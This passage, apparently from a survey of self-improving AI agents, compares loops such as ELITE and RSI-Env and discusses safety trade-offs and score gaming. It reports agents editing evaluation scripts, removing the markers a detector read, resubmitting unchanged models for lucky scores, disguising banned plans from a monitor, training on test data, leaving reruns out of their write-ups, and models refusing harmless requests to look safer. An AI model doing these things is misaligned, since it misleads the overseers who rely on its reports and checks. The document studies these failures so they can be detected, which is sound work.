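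Any single drop could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. If training had no effect on instruction-following, each method would be about as likely to gain as to lose, and the probability of ten losses would be about 0.1%. The true probability is higher because the ten runs shared five starting models and one set of prompts, so their results aren't fully independent. Even so, training seems likely to have slightly weakened instruction-following. In its summary of the study, Anthropic also acknowledges that accepted methods may have harmed abilities that nobody measured.

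Longer runs on larger models, scored by a Petri audit of ten kinds of unsafe behaviour, showed a similar conflict. The agents had to avoid making the model refuse more harmless requests. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6, while the best rejected method scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed the refusal check. The ten safety measures conflicted with each other much less, and 116 of 340 submissions improved all ten. Without the refusal check, the loop would have delivered the higher-scoring model, which would have been safer on nine of the ten measures but would have refused more harmless requests.

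Agents can become less safe when a loop rewards only ability. *SEABench* (2026) tests whether this happens to agents that adapt through experience. Its stress tests are designed to find cases where trying to satisfy users, or pressure from the environment, leads an agent to behave unsafely later. Adapted agents completed more tasks than unchanged agents in all but one of the combinations tested. They also committed 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for the unchanged agents.

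These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the tests search for situations that cause failures. The search may also exaggerate the difference, since it targets failures caused by adaptation. But the results show that task scores and safety can move in opposite directions, so a rising task score gives no assurance about safety.

The owner of the Python agent could add tests of whether it deletes files without permission, exposes passwords or switches off failing checks. The owner would also need about 500 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 24% to 32%, or fewer if both versions face the same situations and often behave alike.

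The version used for comparison also matters. In the August study, every method started from the untrained model and the gate compared each result with that model, so small losses could not build up from one method to the next. A loop that compares each candidate only with the version before it could accept ten changes that each lower the safety score by two points, because each drop would probably be too small for a single comparison to detect. Comparing every candidate with the original version as well would show the 20-point loss.

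## Improving without benchmark scores

The coding loops described so far all use task results to decide which versions to build on. Four papers from late 2026 describe loops that can run without task results. The finished agents are still tested on benchmarks, so the results show how much improvement is possible when no score guides the search.

### How ELITE works

In November 2026, Ren and colleagues introduced ELITE, short for Explore-then-Integrate. Like the two Gödel machines, ELITE keeps the language model fixed and rewrites the scaffold. Unlike them, it runs no new version on a benchmark task until the search is over. Each of its ten generations has five steps:

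1. The language model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements. Each proposal names a limitation in the code, a mechanism to fix it, and the conditions for a complete implementation.
2. The agent implements each proposal separately, in its own copy of the same parent. The seven children therefore differ from the parent in one respect each.
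3. A script checks that each child contains a change, compiles, loads its tools and alters only permitted files. Children that fail drop out.
4. The agent reads summaries of the remaining children, shortlists one to three and reads their code changes in full. It looks for mechanisms that work together and leaves out any that overlap, conflict, are unfinished or add needless complexity. It then writes the chosen mechanisms into a fresh copy of the parent.
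5. A stricter script runs the merged agent through prepared scenarios. It checks that every tool call gets its reply, that messages come in the right order and that the agent stops within its limits. If the merged agent passes, it becomes the next parent. Otherwise the old parent stays.

In one generation, the parent's shell tool didn't report a command's exit status, the number that shows whether the command failed, and it stalled on very long output. One child fixed the status reporting and another fixed the stalling. Ren and colleagues later gave each version a command that printed 100,000 lines and then failed with status 7. The first child timed out, and the second returned the lines without the status. The agent that merged the two children returned both the lines and the status.

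Both faults were visible in the code. A benchmark score might have ranked one child above the other, but it wouldn't have shown that the two fixes should be combined.

### ELITE and the two Gödel machines

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three started from the same simple agent and used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two Gödel machines each guided their search with about 800 attempts at 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks in existing repositories. The researchers then tested the final agents on those 60 tasks, 50 from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from Polyglot. The table gives averages over three complete runs of each method.

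| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |

The comparison on Pro favours the Gödel machines, because the 60 tasks used to score them also guided their searches. Their Pro scores are therefore validation scores, while ELITE's is a test score. Even so, the Huxley-Gödel Machine finished less than two tasks ahead of ELITE. On the other two benchmarks, ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 points, while neither Gödel machine's score moved more than 1.3 points from the starting agent's.

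Every ELITE run beat every Gödel machine run on both benchmarks, so luck in a single search probably doesn't explain ELITE's lead. But all nine runs used the same 50 tasks on each benchmark, a small sample. If two agents get different results on 20% of tasks, the difference between their scores on 50 tasks has a standard error of 6.3 points. ELITE's lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine was 8.0 points on Verified and 4.6 on Polyglot.

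The pattern was similar but weaker with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. ELITE scored 45.6% on Pro, behind the Darwin Gödel Machine at 50.0% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine at 48.3%. It led the Huxley-Gödel Machine by 2.7 points on Verified and 3.3 on Polyglot. Each Gödel machine had only one run with this model.

Gains from score-guided search can transfer to other benchmarks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's original experiments, an agent developed on SWE-bench scored twice as high on Polyglot as the starting agent. The new result shows that such gains can also fail to transfer, and that a search can produce a similar gain on Pro without access to Pro scores.

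ELITE was also cheaper. A run with DeepSeek cost about $8 and took 4.9 hours, compared with $45 and 43 hours for the Darwin Gödel Machine and $30 and 16 hours for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The three methods ran different amounts of work in parallel, so the costs are easier to compare than the times.

### Choosing by score instead

ELITE differs from the Gödel machines in many ways. Ren and colleagues also tested variants of ELITE that each changed one part of the method.

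| Variant | Pro | Verified | Polyglot | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 3 |
| Keeps one child, chosen by a model that reads the code | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% | 1 |
| Keeps one child, chosen by its score on 30 Pro tasks | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 1 |
| Puts all seven proposals into a single child | 78.3% | 72.0% | 66.0% | 1 |
| Makes one proposal per generation and keeps it if valid | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 1 |
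| No validity checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% | 3 |

The two variants that keep a single child give the cleanest test of the score's value, since they differ only in how they choose that child. The variant that chose by score solved five more Pro tasks than the one that chose by reading the code, one more Verified task, and one fewer Polyglot task. The score seems to have helped on Pro, the benchmark that supplied it, and made no visible difference on the other two. If the 30 tasks used for scoring were among the 60 in the final test, selection bias accounts for some of the lead on Pro.

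An owner whose real work closely resembles the Pro tasks would still want the score. For broader work, merging did better than either way of choosing, though each way of choosing was run only once.

Removing the validity checks did much more damage than removing the score. Without the checks, the final agent was no better than the starting agent on Pro and far worse on the other benchmarks. A single change can make an agent fail almost every task. In the first generation that produced an accepted agent, six of the seven children solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the Pro tasks, and the seventh solved 3.3%.

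The checks are crude. In one run, the first check rejected seven of 48 children. A type check that was too strict wrongly rejected six of them, and the seventh had edited a file outside the permitted set. The second check rejected two of seven merged agents, one for using tools in the wrong order and one for making too many calls. Neither check measures whether an agent has become better at fixing bugs, and two of the five updates that passed lowered the Pro score.

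### One environment with different access to feedback

In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) kept the environment the same and varied what the agent knew about its goal. The agent started as Qwen3.8-27B in a minimal scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for summarising its history. It could rewrite the scaffold, build training data and retrain its weights. Each run had up to ten rounds of three hours, and after every accepted update the new version carried out the next round.

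In the most open setting, the agent had to decide what to improve. In the second, it received a broad goal, such as using knowledge more accurately. It received no benchmark names or scores in either setting. In the third, it received the name of a benchmark and could request feedback on it. A controller outside the agent's reach measured the final abilities.

The tests were GPQA Diamond (198 science questions), AIME 2026 (30 competition mathematics problems), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks), and SimpleQA (500 short factual questions). A Terminal-Bench task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

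| Goal | Benchmark feedback | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | – | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Any improvement | No | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Better reasoning | No | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Better tool use | No | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Better use of knowledge | No | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |
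| Higher score on a named benchmark | Yes | – | 60.0% | 18.0% | 65.6% |

The scores with benchmark feedback come from three separate runs, one for each named benchmark.

With an open goal, the system answered 16 more GPQA questions correctly and 24 fewer SimpleQA questions. If the old and new versions disagree on a fifth of the questions, both changes are about two and a half times their standard errors, so the loss is as well supported as the gain. The 3.3-point gain on AIME amounts to one more correct answer. The average over the four benchmarks rose by less than a point. The system's performance had shifted between benchmarks more than it had improved overall, and without scores the system had no direct way to detect this.

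AIME scores are weak evidence of improvement in the other runs too. The run with the tool-use goal gained five correct answers, and the run with the reasoning goal gained none. Qu and colleagues describe the scores as averages over three attempts, but every AIME score in their main table equals a whole number of questions out of 30. Averages over three attempts would usually include fractions of a question, so the scores may come from single attempts, which would make them noisier.

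Benchmark feedback gave the best result on Terminal-Bench, with 16 tasks solved, compared with 13 under the broad tool-use goal and 11 at the start. On SimpleQA, however, the system that could request its score ended with 82 fewer correct answers than the starting system, while the system given only a broad knowledge goal gained 30. That difference is too large to be chance in the scoring, but each setting was run only once, so it could reflect one unlucky search.

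RSI-Env's acceptance rule helps explain how this could happen. The controller accepted any update that loaded and ran, whatever its score. The agent could use the feedback to decide what to try, but it didn't have to return to a better version. An acceptance gate that compared scores would probably have kept the starting system. The experiment therefore tests whether feedback helps an agent propose changes, not how well the same feedback would have worked for choosing between them.

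In the knowledge run, by contrast, the system made a real gain without benchmark scores as feedback. A scaffold update first raised its SimpleQA accuracy from 82.0% to 85.0%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and retrained itself on them, which raised accuracy to 88.0%. Over the whole run, its GPQA score fell by 12.2 points, despite instructions to preserve its other abilities.

### Improving the scaffold for one task at a time

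ELITE and RSI-Env improve the agent before it starts the test tasks. *Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) improves the scaffold while the agent works on unseen tasks, without correct answers or scores.

For each new task, the agent first makes an attempt with the original scaffold. An editing model reads the record of that attempt and writes two modified scaffolds. One changes how the agent works, such as how it plans or checks its files, and the other adds knowledge of the subject. The agent attempts the task again with each. The editing model then compares the three attempts and combines the changes that seem to have helped into one scaffold, which the agent uses for a final attempt. The next task starts from the original scaffold again, but the editing model can consult a library of earlier scaffolds and the lessons drawn from them.

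Xu and colleagues tested this on WorkBuddy-Bench, which covers coding, web and office tasks. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the editor, the method without scores raised Gemini 3.5 Flash from 72.4 to 77.5 points and GLM-5 from 64.2 to 75.7. It did at least as well as Meta-Harness, which used scores on separate training tasks to search for a single better scaffold and reached 76.4 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 69.7 with GLM-5. The method without scores attempted every task four times, but Xu and colleagues found that Meta-Harness used more computation when they included its search.

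Part of the improvement may come from help with the current task rather than from a better scaffold. The editor is instructed to write facts from the task's files into the scaffold, such as which job title in one file matches which position in another, and this can amount to solving the hardest step for the agent. However, the editor doesn't have to be a stronger model. In a further experiment, five models each edited their own scaffolds, and all five improved on all three benchmarks in the study.

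Removing the library shows how much carries over from one task to the next. Without it, Gemini's score fell by 3.1 points on WorkBuddy-Bench, about three-fifths of the total gain, and by 1.8 points on JobBench, a set of professional tasks, or two-fifths of the gain there. These shares are rough because scores for the full method varied by more than two points between runs.

### What takes the place of the score

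All of these loops rely on some outside information. Running code shows whether it works, and the record of a run can reveal flaws in how the agent approached the task. On one JobBench task, the agent never compared figures across its source files or reopened the documents it had written. The editor in Xu and colleagues' system could detect both omissions without knowing the right answer. After the editor added a checking procedure and instructions for comparing the files, the score rose from 43.1 to 77.8.

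Judging whether the content is right is harder. With a larger budget, the same system produces several finished outputs and has a model choose one. On one coding task, the model chose an output that scored 55 points over one that scored 95. On others, all the edited scaffolds shared a false assumption, so comparing them couldn't reveal it.

Tests that the system writes for itself are another substitute, and Qu and colleagues tell their agents to use them. But a system that misunderstands a task is likely to write tests with the same misunderstanding. *VeriEvolve* (2026) describes a method that builds evaluators for tool-using agents without access to the benchmark's own checking program. The method then uses that program to decide which evaluators to admit and which false passes need attention. Self-written tests can reduce the need for outside checks, but something outside the system still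 has to show that the tests are reliable.

The largest contribution probably comes from what the language model already knows about good software. A capable model can see that replacing a whole file to change one line is risky without first failing on benchmark tasks. The clearest example is the agent in *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), which improves itself by reading records of its earlier attempts to edit itself and never sees a benchmark task. Two lines of agents run side by side for ten generations and read each other's records. One line concentrates on new abilities and the other on changing plans when something fails.

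In the first four generations, the agents running GPT-5.6 Sol added exact text replacement, a way to view chosen lines of a file, and instructions for recovering from failure. Yang and colleagues note that such tools resemble designs that earlier research had shown to be effective for coding agents. The records gave the agents a reason to build the tools, but the model may well have learned the designs in training.

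The final agents performed about as well as or better than agents from searches that used scores. With DeepSeek models, both final agents solved 87.3% of 110 SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 81.8% for the starting agent and 81.8% and 86.4% for the agents from two score-guided searches. With GPT-5.6 models, the final agents solved 78.2% and 75.5%, and the score-guided agents solved 77.3% and 76.4%. But the score-guided searches had only ten tasks to learn from. A larger set would have made the comparison more demanding, though the searches would also have required more computation.

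Prior knowledge of good design can also mislead an editor, because its changes may not suit the model that has to use them. When Xu and colleagues had their editor rewrite the scaffold without any trial runs or library, Gemini's score on coding tasks fell from 73.4 to 63.2. In RSI-Env, GPT-5.6 Sol, working as an outside editor with an open goal, made ten updates to the smaller model's scaffold in little over an hour. The smaller model's AIME score fell from 53.3% to 36.7% and its GPQA score from 65.2% to 60.6%, although it had improved on both when working on itself.

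ELITE also changes code without watching the agent work on tasks, and it improved. One likely reason is that the kind of fault it repaired is easy to find and check. The code shows that a tool drops the exit status, and a short local test can confirm the repair. It is much harder to judge by reading whether an extra paragraph of advice will help or distract a particular model.

### Whether the source runs out

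If the improvements come from fixing faults that a model can recognise in the code, progress should slow as those faults disappear. In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, the first accepted update raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only 5.0 points. Ren and colleagues suggest that, once the obvious faults are gone, the remaining problems may depend more on how the agent behaves on tasks.

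The results were less discouraging when ELITE ran on mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5. The starting agent solved 43 of the 60 Pro tasks. The first accepted version solved 44, the third 48 and the sixth 50. Most of the gain came after the first update, even though the starting point was stronger. This was a single run, and it ended after ten generations, so it doesn't show where the gains would stop.

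In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the search kept producing changes, but these increasingly served the self-editing process. From the sixth generation on, the GPT agents mostly built better ways to search, filter and display the records of earlier editing sessions. Their special reader for those records was useful while they edited themselves, but the final agents never used it on any of 269 benchmark tasks. Without feedback from the intended tasks, nothing in the loop favoured tools that would be useful for them.

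The open-ended run in RSI-Env stalled earlier. In almost 29 hours, the system had only one update accepted, a change to its scaffold, and it spent the rest of the time running local tests and studying failures.

A stronger language model brings more knowledge of software design, so switching to one may restart progress, but it won't supply facts that exist only in the owner's work. The Python agent can work out from its own code that it needs a better editor, but not that one project keeps its tests in an odd folder or that a customer's bugs usually involve time zones. It needs contact with the tasks to learn such facts, and logs could provide that contact without a score.

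### Benchmarks behind the design

A loop that uses no benchmark scores can still depend on them indirectly if people used scores to choose its settings. Ren and colleagues tested ELITE with three, five, seven and nine children per generation, on the same benchmarks as the main comparison. Seven, the default, gave the highest average, 76.1%. If they chose the default after seeing those results, they used benchmark scores to design the loop. The effect is probably small here, since five children averaged 74.8% and nine averaged 75.6%.

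The instructions may matter more. ELITE tells its agent not to stack several full passes over a task or add open-ended repair loops. The instructions in Xu and colleagues' system warn that the worst failure in this kind of work is a run that uses its whole budget on reasoning and produces nothing. They also include separate advice for each benchmark. These warnings seem to be lessons from earlier trials, and they could have come from reading logs, from published work or from comparing scores. The strength of the claim that the method needs no benchmark depends on where they came from.

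Yang and colleagues refined their instructions over several trial searches by reading the agents' records and code changes. They didn't test the trial agents on benchmarks, and they finalized the wording before the reported runs. This rules out direct tuning on benchmark scores, but benchmarks still influence what the language model knows, because many of the designs it learned became well known by scoring well on them.

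With this kind of loop, the owner of the Python agent can put all 300 bugs into the sealed test set, because the loop uses none of them. This narrows the margin of error on the final result by about two points. The owner still has to run that test, because valid updates can make the agent worse.

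## Gaming of the score and how it is detected

A score can rise without any gain in skill, and chance is the simplest reason. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, careful checks showed their gains were noise. A change can also raise a score by fitting the features of a single benchmark. For example, training closed 71% of the gap on Open Prompt Injection but almost none on similar tests.

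In score gaming, also called reward hacking, the agent interferes with the evaluator or misuses it. It might change the test scripts, copy the answers, or resubmit the same version until it gets a lucky score. More validation tasks reduce the effect of chance, and more varied benchmarks can show that an agent has improved only on a narrow set of tasks. Neither helps if the agent can edit the test scripts, because an edited script can report success on any number of tasks.

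### Gaming by research and coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced an early case of score gaming. In an experiment separate from the main coding runs, Zhang and colleagues used it to reduce hallucinated tool use, where an agent claims to have run a tool but hasn't. A detector checked the agent's logs for such claims. One agent removed the markers the detector relied on, which raised its score without fixing the hallucination. The agents couldn't edit the archive or the rules for choosing parents, but this one could change the detector's input.

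Chen and colleagues systematically looked for gaming in Anthropic's August 2026 study. After each run, a monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every suspicious record. This process confirmed 39 cheating attempts among 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%).

In 26 of the 39 attempts, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent created training data that copied the benchmark's format and tried to keep the monitor from noticing. In eight, it disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard. None became a method that the study reported.

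Resubmission works because scores vary between runs. Suppose the Python agent's score on its 60 validation bugs has a standard deviation of two bugs from run to run, and its recorded score equals its average. An unchanged copy would pass the three-bug gate about one time in ten. With ten resubmissions, it would have about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once.

### Agents told to raise a named benchmark

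Wen and colleagues had already disqualified gamed entries in Anthropic's April study. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found more varied gaming when they told agents to raise a model's score on a named benchmark. Each agent had internet access, ten hours on one GPU and a small base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Agents could choose their own training method, but the rules barred them from training on the test questions, changing the evaluation code or substituting another model. A language model checked each run for violations, and any run it flagged received the base model's original score.

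In early trials with simpler instructions, a Codex agent changed the evaluation software to inflate its scores, and a Claude agent downloaded a model that already followed instructions instead of training the one it had. Rank and colleagues then clarified the rules and added the judge. The agents' reasoning showed that they understood the rules, but when the researchers tested more agents, the judge still flagged five of them a total of 23 times for using test data. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest overall score, received 12 of these flags in 84 runs, or 14%.

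Some agents loaded the test questions directly as training data. Others copied questions into what they called synthetic examples. In one case, Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied questions, which made the copying harder to spot. The model also studied individual test failures and wrote training examples to fix them. A self-improvement loop is supposed to use its feedback set this way, but here it was gaming because those questions also counted towards the final score.

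Some violations may have been mistakes. The public copy of one benchmark labels its test questions "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice that they were test questions. In another run, the same agent acknowledged after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's interface to generate training data, but used it for that anyway at about hour seven. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the model could read. Such mistakes inflate the score just as much as deliberate cheating does.

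Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but their results only weakly support this. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished second, scoring 21.6% to Opus 4.6's 23.2%, and was not flagged for cheating. Kimi K2.5 scored only 10.3% but cheated on four benchmarks.

Newer models also differ widely in how often they game their evaluations. The startup Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports gaming rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The owner of a self-improving system therefore can't infer a model's gaming rate from its general ability, and a rate measured in one set of scenarios may not apply to a different self-improvement loop.

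### Reporting the best of several runs

Agents can also game a score by reporting their results selectively. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training method that matched the gains from a recent human-written paper they had never seen. That paper's method, SDPO, has a model learn from its own mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

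When they struggled to make progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

When Epoch excluded the gains from reruns, Fable 5's method showed no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but this fell to 15% when Epoch counted only the legitimate part of the method and compared scores after similar training times. The records show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, but Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

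The write-ups also made the methods seem newer and more useful than they were. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, which removed some of the benefit of using agents for the research.

### What each safeguard catches and misses

Placing the evaluator outside the system an agent can edit prevents the agent from rewriting its own tests, but everything the evaluator reads has to be outside too. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment, the agent could change the logs the detector read, so it could defeat the detector without editing it.

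Published benchmarks often lack this separation. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that exploited the software that runs and scores benchmark tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving any tasks. The team built the agent to find such weaknesses, so its scores show that this kind of gaming is possible, not how often ordinary agents do it.

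Sealed tasks can reveal that a score depends on copied or memorised answers, because the agent has no access to the sealed answers, but not that the scoring program has a fault affecting every task. A sealed set can also leak through the language model's training data. When Epoch gave its task to newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO but didn't mention the source. If the owner of the Python agent switches to a newer model, that model may have seen the published fixes for some of the sealed bugs.

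Limiting queries makes resubmission less useful. In the August study, a limit would have addressed the only kind of cheating that reached the top three. The owner can also average repeated scores for the same version instead of keeping the best one. But a query limit does little against an agent that has copied the answers, because that agent needs only one submission.

Code review before scoring can catch banned data and substituted models. Chen and colleagues used one monitor to check the training code against the rules and another to compare it with the agent's written description. The evaluator scored only the exact code that had been approved. Code review can't detect a lucky rerun, because the code is legitimate. A plan can also mislead a reviewer, as the eight disguised plans were meant to. The agents and the monitor that checked their code both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may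 have shared some blind spots.

Having a fresh agent reproduce a result tests whether the gain depends on something peculiar to the original run, such as leaked answers or an altered evaluator. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, this check exposed all the badly overfitted results. But some misleading gains are easy to reproduce. If a model looks safer because it refuses every doubtful request, a fresh agent can follow the same strategy and get the same inflated score. The reproduced version therefore needs a test that doesn't share the original evaluator's weakness.

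### Why a detected rate is only a lower bound

A monitor counts only the gaming it recognises. If it finds a share $s$ of all gamed attempts and raises no false alarms, then $C$ confirmed cases imply about

$$G = \frac{C}{s}$$

gamed attempts in total. If Chen and colleagues' monitor found half of them, the 39 confirmed cases would imply 78, or 4.9% of all proposals. If it found a fifth, they would imply 195, or 12%.

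The second review in that study covered only flagged records, so it could remove false alarms but couldn't recover cases the monitor had missed. A detected rate is a lower bound only if the confirmed cases are genuine. Rank and colleagues warn that their judge may have made errors in both directions, so some of their 23 flags could be wrong.

The cases monitors find also tend to be obvious. One PostTrainBench agent left a comment in its code explaining that it was repeating the test data to overfit. Another wrote in its script that it was submitting a substitute model. Chen and colleagues note that their own agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs. Even with a perfect monitor, finding no cases in 84 runs would rule out only rates above about 3.5%.

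The owner also has to decide how detected cases affect the score. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, with 50 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 20 gamed successes. Its success rate is 70% if the gamed attempts count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and 62.5% if the owner leaves them out. In practice, when METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

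If the loop drops candidates that the monitor flags, it favours those that don't game the score, but it also favours those whose gaming the monitor misses. After many rounds, fewer flags could mean that gaming has become rarer or that the monitor is missing more of it.

### Whether benchmarks are the cause

Benchmarks make some forms of gaming easier because their questions are often public, their scoring is automatic, and an agent can usually try again. Visible scoring code seems especially risky. According to Buntz, METR found in 2025 that models gamed the score in up to 100% of attempts on certain research tasks where they could see the scoring function.

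A loop can also exploit a signal that doesn't come from a benchmark. In Chen and colleagues' Petri runs, models could look safer to the judge by refusing more harmless requests. On a model with 72 billion parameters, the four highest-scoring versions did this and had become worse at grade-school arithmetic. The researchers added gates against two other ways to look safe, recognising the audit and producing babble that contained nothing for the judge to object to. This can happen without any agent intending it, because selecting by the judge's score favours such models.

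A system can still game the evaluation when it judges its own work instead of relying on an outside evaluator. In Epoch's test, the agents' write-ups of their own work were less reliable than the results that Epoch checked. A loop without scores, such as ELITE, creates less incentive to inflate any one number, but a useless change can still pass its validity checks.

Gaming is a risk with any signal that a system can influence or that a self-improvement loop selects on. A benchmark gives the system's owner more ways to check the result than the system's own judgment does, because someone else can rerun the benchmark, inspect its scoring and replace its tasks.

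Rewarding gaming during training can also make it more common later. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude Opus on the worst training tasks they could find, to study the effect of faulty benchmarks. The model often cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than ordinary Opus on safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading. But it complied with harmful requests when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. In a loop that updates the model's weights, rewarding gaming in one round could make scores less trustworthy in later rounds without changing the results of ordinary safety tests.
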